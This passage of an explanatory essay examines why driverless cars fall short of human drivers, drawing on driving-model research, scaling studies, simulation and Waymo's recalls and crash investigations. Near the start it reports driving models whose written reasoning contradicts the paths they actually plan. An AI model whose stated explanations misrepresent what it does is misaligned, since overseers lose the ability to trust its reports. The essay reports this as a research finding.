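| A contradictory decision inserted into its reasoning | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Images and reasoning, but no information on its motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model drove just as well with the wrong images, the wrong reasoning or no images. It had learned to extend its recent path, the same shortcut that helped a blind network in some of LEAD's short tests. When Song and colleagues reversed the sideways movement in its recorded path, the model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but in every plan they inspected it still wrote a correct argument for the original direction.

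This failure shows that training on ordinary driving does little to make the model use its general knowledge, and that a high score on ordinary scenes isn't evidence that the model uses it. It doesn't show that general knowledge is useless for driving. The failure also makes a written explanation a poor basis for trusting the car.

Wagner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in rare scenes. Depending on the model, the actions stated in its reasoning disagreed at least partly with the path it planned in 50% to 97% of scenes. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner, they agreed fully in only 14% of scenes. When they disagreed, the reasoning was usually right. Converting the stated actions directly into a path with a simple model of the car's motion typically improved the driving.

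So some models' driving falls short of their knowledge, at least partly because language and steering are poorly connected. Training can strengthen this connection. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tied each step of the reasoning to the objects in the image that mattered for the decision. Across eight models, the average error of the planned path on Waymo's rare scenes fell by about 8%, and the raters' score rose by less than 2%. The models also took 0.32 seconds less per frame, the time a car at 25 mph takes to travel 3.6 metres.

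### Predicting what happens next

LeCun thinks a driver mostly needs a world model, which does not involve talking about the scene. Several driving systems now contain a network that predicts the near future. Such a network is different from a learned simulator like the Waymo World Model.

*PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks. The first condenses what the cameras recorded over the next four seconds into a compact description. Training adjusts this description to improve the planned path, so it keeps what matters for driving and can drop other details. The second network is given only the past and learns to produce the same description. Only the second network runs in the car, where it helps generate possible paths and choose among them.

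On NAVSIM, the system's score rose from 93.1 to 93.8. The number of scenes scoring zero fell from 314 to 237, out of about 12,000. Among these failures, collisions fell by 62%, but the car left the drivable area slightly more often. This makes sense because the road layout doesn't change in four seconds, so foresight adds little to staying on it.

Predicting the future doesn't account for all of the 62%, because the comparison system also lacked a component that summarises past camera frames. Adding only this component raised the score for avoiding collisions from 98.3 to 98.8, and then adding prediction raised it to 98.9. Prediction did more for keeping a safe margin, raising that score from 95.3 to 96.3.

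The kind of prediction mattered too. Training the network to reproduce general features of the future scene added only 0.1 points to the overall score, while the version shaped by planning added 0.4. A version that saw the real future frames scored 95.0, so even perfect foresight adds less than two points on this test. Foresight might help more in rare scenes. PlanWAM meets only part of LeCun's definition of a world model, because it predicts one future from the past, not how that future would change with each path the car could take.

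#### Errors in predicting other drivers

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) examines driving networks that receive the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so they don't have to interpret images. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a network's internal signals where it expected another vehicle to be one to four seconds later.

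The signal for the vehicle about to be hit stayed weak until about one second before impact. At 30 mph, a car is then 13 metres from a stationary object and can't stop in time. Training on more scenes taught the networks to ignore distant vehicles but not to pick out the dangerous ones nearby.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the networks' predictions to see whether their plans would change. The plans changed in 113 of 181 cases. In 147 cases, the researchers inserted a false conflict to see if the network would avoid it. Only the other 34 edits corrected a real mistake, which often restored a sensible plan. The researchers read the new plans from the network's internal signals without testing them on the simulated road, so the study shows that predictions influence plans but doesn't show how many crashes better predictions would prevent.

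These networks had accurate information about nearby vehicles and still recognised the danger late, which is evidence against the perception explanation. But the ability to predict that another driver will cut in may come from practice in traffic as much as from general understanding of the world. In the same experiments, a network that learned by trial and error in simulation crashed much less often than one that imitated human drivers, though it too recognised the danger late.

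### Watching traffic before driving

Children spend years watching traffic before they drive. The closest machine counterpart is pretraining on unlabelled video. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes a project at the software company Applied Intuition that uses about two million clips from online dashcam videos.

Existing AI models act as teachers for a student model. One teacher works out the three-dimensional shape of the scene, another labels things like roads and pedestrians, and a third finds what is moving. The student is given only the first few frames of a clip, while the teachers are given all of it, so the student has to predict what comes next. It then learns to plan paths from a much smaller set of recorded human driving.

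With only 10% of NAVSIM's training data, the student scored 81.4. DINOv3, an image network that had not trained on these videos, needed all the data to do as well, according to *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (2026). With all the data, the student scored 85.2 using a single front camera, against about 66 for the blind network and 95 for human drivers.

Pretraining on video can also replace some of the labelling used to teach a network to perceive. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) pretrained a network on driving video with the same family of methods as V-JEPA 2, the model that LeCun presents as progress towards a world model. With a simple planner and no labelled objects, the network scored nearly as well on NAVSIM as the best systems that use such labels.

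Both results suggest that watching can replace some practice. They are weaker evidence that general understanding helps, because dashcams record other people's driving from the front of the car. What a network learns from them is somewhere between what a person learns in childhood and what a driver learns from experience. The saving is also much smaller than a teenager's. With dashcam video, a network needed about a tenth as much recorded driving to reach the same score, while Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as a teenager, childhood included.

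## Does more driving experience close the gap?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives a clear account of why driverless cars might just need more experience. In about 2014, a friend at the project that became Waymo arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was nearly ready. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it was still "nowhere near done".

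Karpathy calls the work of making a system more reliable a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes about the same amount of work, and Karpathy thinks his team got through two or three of them in five years. Much of the work is fixing odd behaviour that shows up only when the product is used in the real world.

A perfect ride is weak evidence that a car is reliable, because a car that fails on one ride in ten gives a perfect ride the other nine times. Human drivers are much more reliable than that. At the Insurance Institute's rate of about four police-reported crashes per million miles, a person completes 99.996% of ten-mile trips without one. Fatal crashes happen about once in 45 million miles, so 99.99998% of ten-mile trips are completed without a fatal crash.

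### How much of the long tail has a fleet met?

Suppose an event happens on average r times per mile and a fleet drives n miles. If such events strike independently, the chance that the fleet has never met one is:

P(never met) = e^(−rn)

An event that happens once in a billion miles on average would be expected 0.271 times in Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles, so there is a 76% chance that no Waymo car has met it.

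One such event hardly matters, but there may be many. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, a fleet would encounter one of them about every million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than four million miles a week, would encounter about four a week. After 271 million miles, it would have had about 271 encounters, some of them repeats, and would not yet have encountered about 760 of the 1,000 kinds.

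A fleet would meet odd events just as often if there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. But extra driving would then teach it far less about the next one:

| Miles driven | Share of kinds still new, if there are 1,000 | Share still new, if there are 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 76% | 99.7% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 99% |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100 billion | Practically none | 37% |

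Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, but a company could use its own records to estimate which. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds met exactly once by the total number of encounters. In the example with 1,000 kinds, a fleet with 271 encounters would have met about 207 kinds exactly once, so the estimated chance would be 207 divided by 271, or about 76%.

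The answer also depends on what the software treats as the same kind of event. A toy drone dropping into the road is new to a network that has learned only about balls, but not to a person. If software could sort the 1,000 kinds into ten groups of 100 and handle everything in a group alike, it would meet each group once every ten million miles on average. After 50 million miles, it would have less than a 1% chance of having missed a given group. General understanding would reduce the number of miles a car needs.

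Individual drivers get very little practice with events this rare. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 600,000 miles, and in either version of the example, a little under half of such drivers would meet at least one of the odd events. If most of them cope when it happens, practice with that event can't be the reason. Every car in a fleet can learn from what one car encounters, which is an advantage over individual drivers, but the fleet needs this only if the software can't work out a response from what it already knows.

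By the same formula, Karpathy's rule would hold for miles if all kinds of rare events were equally rare. With 1,000 such kinds, every further 2.3 billion miles cuts the share that is still new by a factor of ten, so each nine takes the same number of miles. But real events vary in rarity, and a fleet meets the more common kinds early. The ones left over are rarer, so each nine takes more miles than the one before. Nines can still arrive at a steady pace if the fleet grows fast enough or if engineers find other ways to improve the software.

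### Miles to learn and miles to prove

A company needs driving miles to train its software and to prove that its cars are safe, and the number needed for each can differ enormously. For training, the software needs examples of situations it handles badly, which engineers can choose, repeat and take from human driving. Proof of safety requires miles that represent the service as it runs, with no person at the wheel.

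Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes a lot of driving because serious crashes are rare. If people have a fatal crash once in 45 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 135 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Any fleet that drives long enough will have some fatal crashes, and then the comparison takes more miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, it would typically take about 2.4 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance, and if they were 10% safer, about 11 billion. Much larger differences show up sooner, which is why Waymo could already report far fewer serious injuries than its human benchmark.

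A large software update makes the car a somewhat different driver, so miles driven before it count as evidence only if the company can show that the new version is at least as good. Karpathy also suspects remote staff do more than most people expect, though he admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. If staff rescue a car on one trip in a thousand, the safety record reflects both the car's driving and the staff's help.

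Musk's figure of 10 billion miles is close to the 11 billion needed to prove a 10% reduction in fatal crashes, but Tesla's supervised miles can't prove that, because a person is there to take over. They can only help the software learn, and it isn't clear why learning should take 10 billion miles.

### Two fleets compared

Tesla and Waymo have collected driving experience in very different ways, so comparing them is a kind of natural experiment. Tesla's cars had driven more than 10 billion supervised miles by 4 May 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), a report on a Chinese motoring site. By late April they were adding about 29 million miles a day, double the rate at the start of the year. At that pace, Tesla's customers cover Waymo's rider-only total in under ten days.

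Tesla's unsupervised miles are a tiny fraction of this. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the company's robotaxis reached one million in early September, up from 380,000 six weeks earlier. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving and tests.

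If the sheer number of miles decided how well a car drives, Tesla should be far ahead, with about 37 times as many as Waymo. Instead, Waymo ran cars without drivers years earlier and still runs a much larger driverless service. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the experience explanation. It doesn't show what gives Waymo its lead, because the fleets differ in almost everything else:

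| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 271 million rider-only, through June 2026 | 10 billion supervised, by May 2026 |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Stored maps | Very detailed | Much less reliance on them |
| Where the cars drive | Selected areas | Almost anywhere customers go |
| Who deals with a mistake | The software, sometimes with remote advice | The person at the wheel |

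Karpathy attributes Waymo's early start to its sensors, which fits the perception explanation, though he expects Tesla's cheaper approach to spread further eventually. Maps and a limited operating domain also make Waymo's task easier. A car that drives the same streets every day encounters fewer surprises than one that has to work on any road in the country.

The data also differs in quality. When a customer takes over just before a mistake, Tesla learns that something was wrong but not how the software would have recovered. Tesla also can't use everything its cars record. At 30 mph, 29 million miles a day is nearly a million hours of driving, filmed by eight cameras, so the company presumably keeps only a small selection.

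Waymo's belief in rider-only miles has a different problem, because a company can collect those miles only once its software is good enough to drive alone. A large total is therefore partly a result of good driving. Waymo had few such miles when it first removed its safety drivers. Other work, including years of supervised testing and simulation, had already made the cars good enough to start.

### Measured returns to more data

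Experiments that change little besides the amount of data avoid most of these problems. The largest is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of manual driving by safety drivers. Waymo has since driven about 50 times that distance without anyone at the wheel, so a company's headline mileage is a poor guide to how much data its software learns from.

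They trained 84 networks of different sizes. Each network receives a description of the scene over the past five seconds, with lanes, traffic lights and the positions of road users, and predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11. As the researchers increased the computing power, raising the size of the network and the amount of data together, the prediction error fell along a curve of this form:

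error = a × C^b + floor

Here C is the computing power used in training, b is a negative number, and the floor is the error that remains however large C becomes. The researchers then adapted the networks to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A network failed a scene if it caused a collision or travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell towards a floor in a similar way.

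More data and larger networks made the simulated car drive better, but how far this can go depends on what causes the floor. People are partly unpredictable, and no amount of data will change that. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that their limited dataset, heavily overlapping examples and simplified description of the scene contribute to the floor. If the simplified description is the cause, extra miles alone won't help, because the network never receives the detail it needs. That would be a failure of perception, or at least of the link between perception and planning.

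The best driving network for a given amount of computing power was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does, along with many examples to cover uncommon situations. This is evidence that experience matters more than general knowledge, though their test scenes come from Waymo's own driving and may contain few events that require outside knowledge.

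Watching other drivers also helps. When the researchers trained networks only on the other road users in their recordings, every ten miles helped as much as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so ordinary dashcam video may help less.

More driving data seemed to help much less in a study of a simpler system that drives directly from camera images. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained the system at Nvidia on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured its error as the distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's actual position. Starting from the largest dataset, they estimated that reducing this error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000.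 Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%.

A larger image network matched the smaller network's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. This supports the LessWrong essay's argument that small networks need more miles, at least for software that has to interpret images.

The results of closed-loop tests on two highway routes with little traffic were more worrying. The average distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. Thirty-two times as much data made the plans match human driving more closely, but the car got no farther before leaving the road. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding mistakes, the same problem that held back LEAD's student on longer routes.

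#### Which miles help?

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study of about 30,000 hours of driving that involved the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The open-loop error kept falling, by about 12% for every doubling of the data. In closed-loop tests, the safety score rose quickly at first, but its rise slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, out of four million.

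They then changed the mixture of the data while keeping the total amount constant. They picked two kinds of scene involving side roads that the software handled badly, and added examples of each. Doubling the examples cut the error in those scenes by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23% to 33%. Only hundreds or thousands of examples were added, yet they reduced error in those scenes about as much as doubling the whole dataset did in the average scene.

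Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), also at Nvidia, made this kind of selection systematic in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divided recorded clips into groups, for instance by city, and used small trial runs to measure how much each group improved the driving score and how quickly the benefit wore off. Their method then added clips one at a time from whichever group had the largest predicted gain. It matched the result of training on all the data with 42% fewer clips.

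These results suggest that the right kind of experience matters more than the number of miles driven. However, engineers can double the examples only for scenes they know to be a problem, not for scenes that no car in the fleet has encountered.

Networks may also fail to learn the skill that matters from more data. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues on networks that are given other vehicles' positions, the gains from imitation levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or roughly 50 hours. When the researchers randomly removed other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the networks drove worse. They had apparently learned to rely on other vehicles being present in ways that have little to do with safety.

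### Practice instead of imitation

If imitation teaches too little about recovering from mistakes, letting the software practise should help. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on openpilot, a driver-assistance program with public code that already runs in people's cars. It keeps its lane and follows the vehicle ahead but can't turn at junctions. The researchers left its image network unchanged and retrained only about 5% of its parameters.

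The researchers first trained the network to imitate recorded human driving along a route. It then practised for five rounds, driving by itself through photographic reconstructions of real streets. In most rounds, a helper program with an exact map worked out how the car should have steered back from wherever it had ended up. In the others, the training only penalised plans that came too close to obstacles, road edges or, in one round, the wrong lanes. After each round, the researchers retrained the network on everything gathered so far.

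The final test had 433 new scenes. A car scored zero if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres from its route, and otherwise scored up to 1 for making progress.

| Version | Average score | Scenes scored zero | Of these, left the road or route | Of these, hit something in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as released | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After imitating people | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
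| After five rounds of practice | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

Practice raised the score by 0.142. About four fifths of that gain came in the first two rounds, from fewer than 2,000 short drives. The last three rounds together added 0.027, and the final one added nothing measurable. The test's design partly explains why the gains shrank, because the score can't exceed 1 and the last four rounds reused the same 719 scenes. New streets might have taught the car more.

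Practice cut the number of scenes in which the car left its road or route by more than two thirds, but front collisions didn't fall at all. The helper program corrected steering and gave no commands to slow down. To avoid the vehicle ahead, the car relied on openpilot's original estimate of that vehicle's position and on a hand-written speed rule. When the researchers removed the rule, front collisions rose from 15 to 76. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether practice could teach braking, so the result shows only that the car improved at steering, the skill its practice corrected.

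More imitation didn't close the gap either. A version trained longer to copy human drivers matched their recorded paths more closely, but it caused a collision or left the road in more scenes. The researchers point out that a recording is a poor guide once the car is somewhere the human never went, at a different time and with the traffic in a different position.

Openpilot needed little practice because, like a teenager, it had already learned a lot. It began with an image network trained on a great deal of real driving, and it could already hold a lane. Gigaflow's drivers, by contrast, started from nothing and learned many of their harder skills only after 90 million kilometres.

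### Experience that never happened

Simulation can give driverless cars experience of rare events without the miles needed to encounter them on the road. If an event happens once in a billion miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 billion miles to encounter it 100 times. A simulator can produce 100 versions of it in an afternoon, if someone can describe it.

Older simulators need artists to build each scene, or can only replay and slightly alter real recordings. A learned simulator generates new scenes. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, most of which presumably have nothing to do with driving. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, so that the simulated car receives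 the kinds of data a real one would.

Engineers control the simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can move other road users and alter the road layout or the traffic lights. And they can describe in words the conditions they want, such as snow, fog or a time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry blocking the road while facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

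Waymo's simulator is a real advance over one trained only on a fleet's own recordings, which has little basis for generating situations the fleet has never met. It also blurs the distinction between experience and the other explanations for the gap. A car that learns to avoid a simulated tornado gains driving experience, but the information about what a tornado looks like came from sources other than driving. Waymo hasn't published how much the simulator improves its cars, so its value for rare events is plausible but unconfirmed.

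A driving system can learn from a simulator only what the simulator can generate. Engineers can request an elephant because they have thought of one, but a fleet on real roads also encounters things nobody thought to request. Random variation helps because the generator can combine things in ways its users didn't plan, but it still draws on its training videos.

A generated scene can also look realistic but behave wrongly. In a simulated flood, the water may reflect the sky perfectly, but if the car can drive through 60 centimetres of it unharmed when it should float, practice will teach it to do the same on a real road. Simulated elephants, crowds and frightened drivers raise the same problem, because the car has to learn how they react. Somebody also has to decide how the car should have responded, since a video generator doesn't supply that.

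More driving data may not be what these generators need most. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes more than 200 training runs of networks that generate driving video. Repeating the same 5,500 hours worked about as well as adding fresh footage, and larger networks kept improving at a predictable rate. But the study measures how well the networks model video, which doesn't guarantee that the floods they generate have the right depth.

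The best evidence on how artificial examples affect driving comes from Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*. They started with a planner trained on real recordings and a large pool of simulated driving. For each simulated example, they estimated whether training on it would push the planner towards the way it behaves in scenes it already handles well. They then kept the best quarter. On NAVSIM v2's standard test, where human drivers score 90.3, the planner scored as follows:

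| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 84.8 |
| Real recordings and the whole simulated pool | 85.5 |
| Real recordings and a random quarter of the pool | 85.7 |
| Real recordings and the best quarter | 88.3 |

Adding the whole pool of simulated examples barely helped, while adding only the chosen quarter helped five times as much. The best examples also differed from one planner to another, so a company can't buy a good set of simulated miles and assume it will suit its own software.

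This method judges each example by how it affects driving in scenes from real recordings. It can find the simulated merges that improve real merging, but it cannot score a simulated tornado, because the recordings contain no tornado. A fairer test of synthetic experience would train one car with a generated version of a rare event and another without it, then stage the real event for both on a closed track.

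## What do the recent mistakes of driverless cars show?

Companies rarely publish tests of how their cars handle staged unusual events, so most of the evidence comes from mistakes on public roads. An American company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect and how it was discovered. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

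The same three questions apply to each case. Did the car detect what mattered? If so, did the software work out what it meant for the car's driving? Had the system encountered similar cases before? The public record often has answers to only one or two of these questions.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, as saying that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

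Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean that the software never found the signs in its camera images, or that it found them but didn't connect them with the ramp ahead. Ramp signs are made to be read at speed, so a person could probably read them in the recordings. If so, the sensors captured the signs clearly enough, and the error was in the software.

Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a mistake in choosing between dangers, and the second is a mistake in seeing or interpreting the scene.

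Traffic cones show the difference between seeing and interpreting. On a freeway they stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them, so a planner that knows the exact position of every cone can still find plenty of room. The lane is closed only because drivers, by convention, treat a row of cones as a barrier. Software has to get that convention from rules, examples or general knowledge.

Waymo updated its software between 16 and 29 June to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might already be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars drove into lanes closed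 off with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

The day after that, a Waymo car tried to overtake a patrol car that was slowing all the traffic behind it on a highway, a manoeuvre American police call a traffic break. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. It had presumably detected the patrol car, since it was steering around it. A driver who has never met a traffic break would probably guess that the police don't want anyone to pass when they hold back every lane. Of all the freeway mistakes, this one looks most like a lack of general understanding.

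California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide on 18 November. It filed a new recall the next day. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed in the closed-lane incidents. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

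Waymo's cars regularly meet cones on city streets but have driven relatively few freeway miles, which gives some support to the experience explanation. The software didn't learn enough from the 13 entries that Waymo described in its June filing to prevent the 11 that followed. Thirteen is a small number of real examples, but engineers can simulate as many closures as they like.

The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 happening on just three dates. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mistakenly enters a closure, the next to arrive is likely to do the same until someone intervenes. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, and one who enters a closed lane may warn off the driver behind.

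### How many cars did Waymo recall?

Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently for each recall, and says the recalls covered the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, notes a report that gave 3,871. That is the number in the June filing, so 4,488 is almost certainly right for November.

| Filing | Subject | Vehicles |
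|---|---|---|
| December 2025 recall | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 recall | Driving into floodwater | 3,791 |
| June 2026 recall | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 query | Whether the school-bus remedy worked | 2,895 |
| November 2026 recall | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 recall | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 |

The five recalls total 19,705 vehicles, more than four times the size of the fleet, because they cover largely the same cars. The recalls grew from 3,067 to 4,488 vehicles mostly because Waymo bought more cars, so their size doesn't measure how serious the defects were.

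### The officer who went out of sight

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the officer had probably told the car to wait.

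The car had detected the officer and understood the gesture well enough to obey it, but it stopped obeying when the officer disappeared from view. The software might have dropped the officer from its list of objects after too many frames without a detection. Or it might have kept the officer on the list but stopped applying the order because it could no longer see anyone giving it. Press accounts of the recall don't establish which fault occurred.

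People find this easy. LeCun's chart of what babies learn includes that hidden objects still exist, and any adult knows that an instruction to wait still applies when a bus hides the person who gave it. But a car doesn't need general understanding to do the same, because a programmer could write a rule that a stop signal stays in force until someone cancels it. Waymo finished its update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

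Waymo had prepared its cars to deal with officers. In August it said that its vision-language model helps interpret things like hand signals at a crash site. It is not public whether the model played any part in this collision, or whether Waymo had trained its software for an officer who disappears from view.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, as in most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. According to School Transportation News, the car passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, under the title *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

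In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained one reason its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Its software is designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions by a different method. With this version, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

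So the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but it wrongly predicted what the bus would do, and its planner then ranked getting out of the way above staying put. Better sensors would not have prevented this. A shortage of driving doesn't explain it either, because Waymo had passed 100 million miles by that July, and its cars had handled these encounters better before an update introduced the behaviour. Total mileage is a poor measure of any one skill if each new version can make that skill worse.

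Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed a fix in every car by 17 November 2025, and that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix had worked. The agency found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, as Claims Journal reports in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

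The causes of the later incidents are still unknown. The old defect may have survived the fix in some form, or the cars may have had other problems with school buses all along. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog's close reading of the agency's document. Waymo says it has improved its software further and has received no citations since March.

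#### A wrong answer from a person

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one of the later incidents. Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

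The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

In this case the software's first response was right. It detected something like a school bus with active signals, stopped, and asked the right question. But it couldn't answer that question alone, even on a clear morning and with lights and signs designed to catch the eye. A person with general understanding and a view through the cameras made the deciding error. The case is apparently the school-bus incident in the report from Senator Markey's office.

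An attentive driver would have stayed put, and that has to be the standard for driving past children. But it would be odd to say the car fell short of human drivers in general, since five people made the same mistake without asking anyone. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. According to Audacy, it is also looking at Waymo cars in Austin that drove past lowered barriers at a railway crossing and the wrong way on a university campus.

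### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica turned into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital by ambulance.

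KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's statement that the car detected the child and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also said that, according to its own model, an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. These figures suggest the car reacted quickly once the child was visible. But the model doesn't account for caution before the child appeared, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph in the first place.

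A small difference in speed would have mattered. The distance a car needs to brake from one speed to another depends on the difference between the squares of the two speeds. Taking 6 mph as the speed at impact:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

With the same delay and braking, a car that started below about 16 mph would have stopped before it reached the child. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The calculation relies on Waymo's own figure for the impact speed, and a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when she was somewhere else. Still, the calculation shows how much a little caution beforehand can help compared with a faster reaction.

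This case resembles the example of the ball between parked cars, but here the clue was a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough under these conditions. The car was driving 8 mph under the limit, possibly because of the school, but it may instead have slowed for the queue or still have been speeding up after its turn. Only Waymo could find out which, from its records.

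As for experience, Waymo's cars must have passed thousands of schools, and a child running out from between vehicles is an obvious case to simulate. Similar practice taught the camera driver in the Pictura experiments to slow down near blind corners. If the investigators find that the car didn't allow for a hidden child, it is unlikely to be because its engineers overlooked that possibility.

### Two older cases

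Software failed at a much more basic level in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Braking hard after a half-second delay, it would have needed less than 40 metres to stop.

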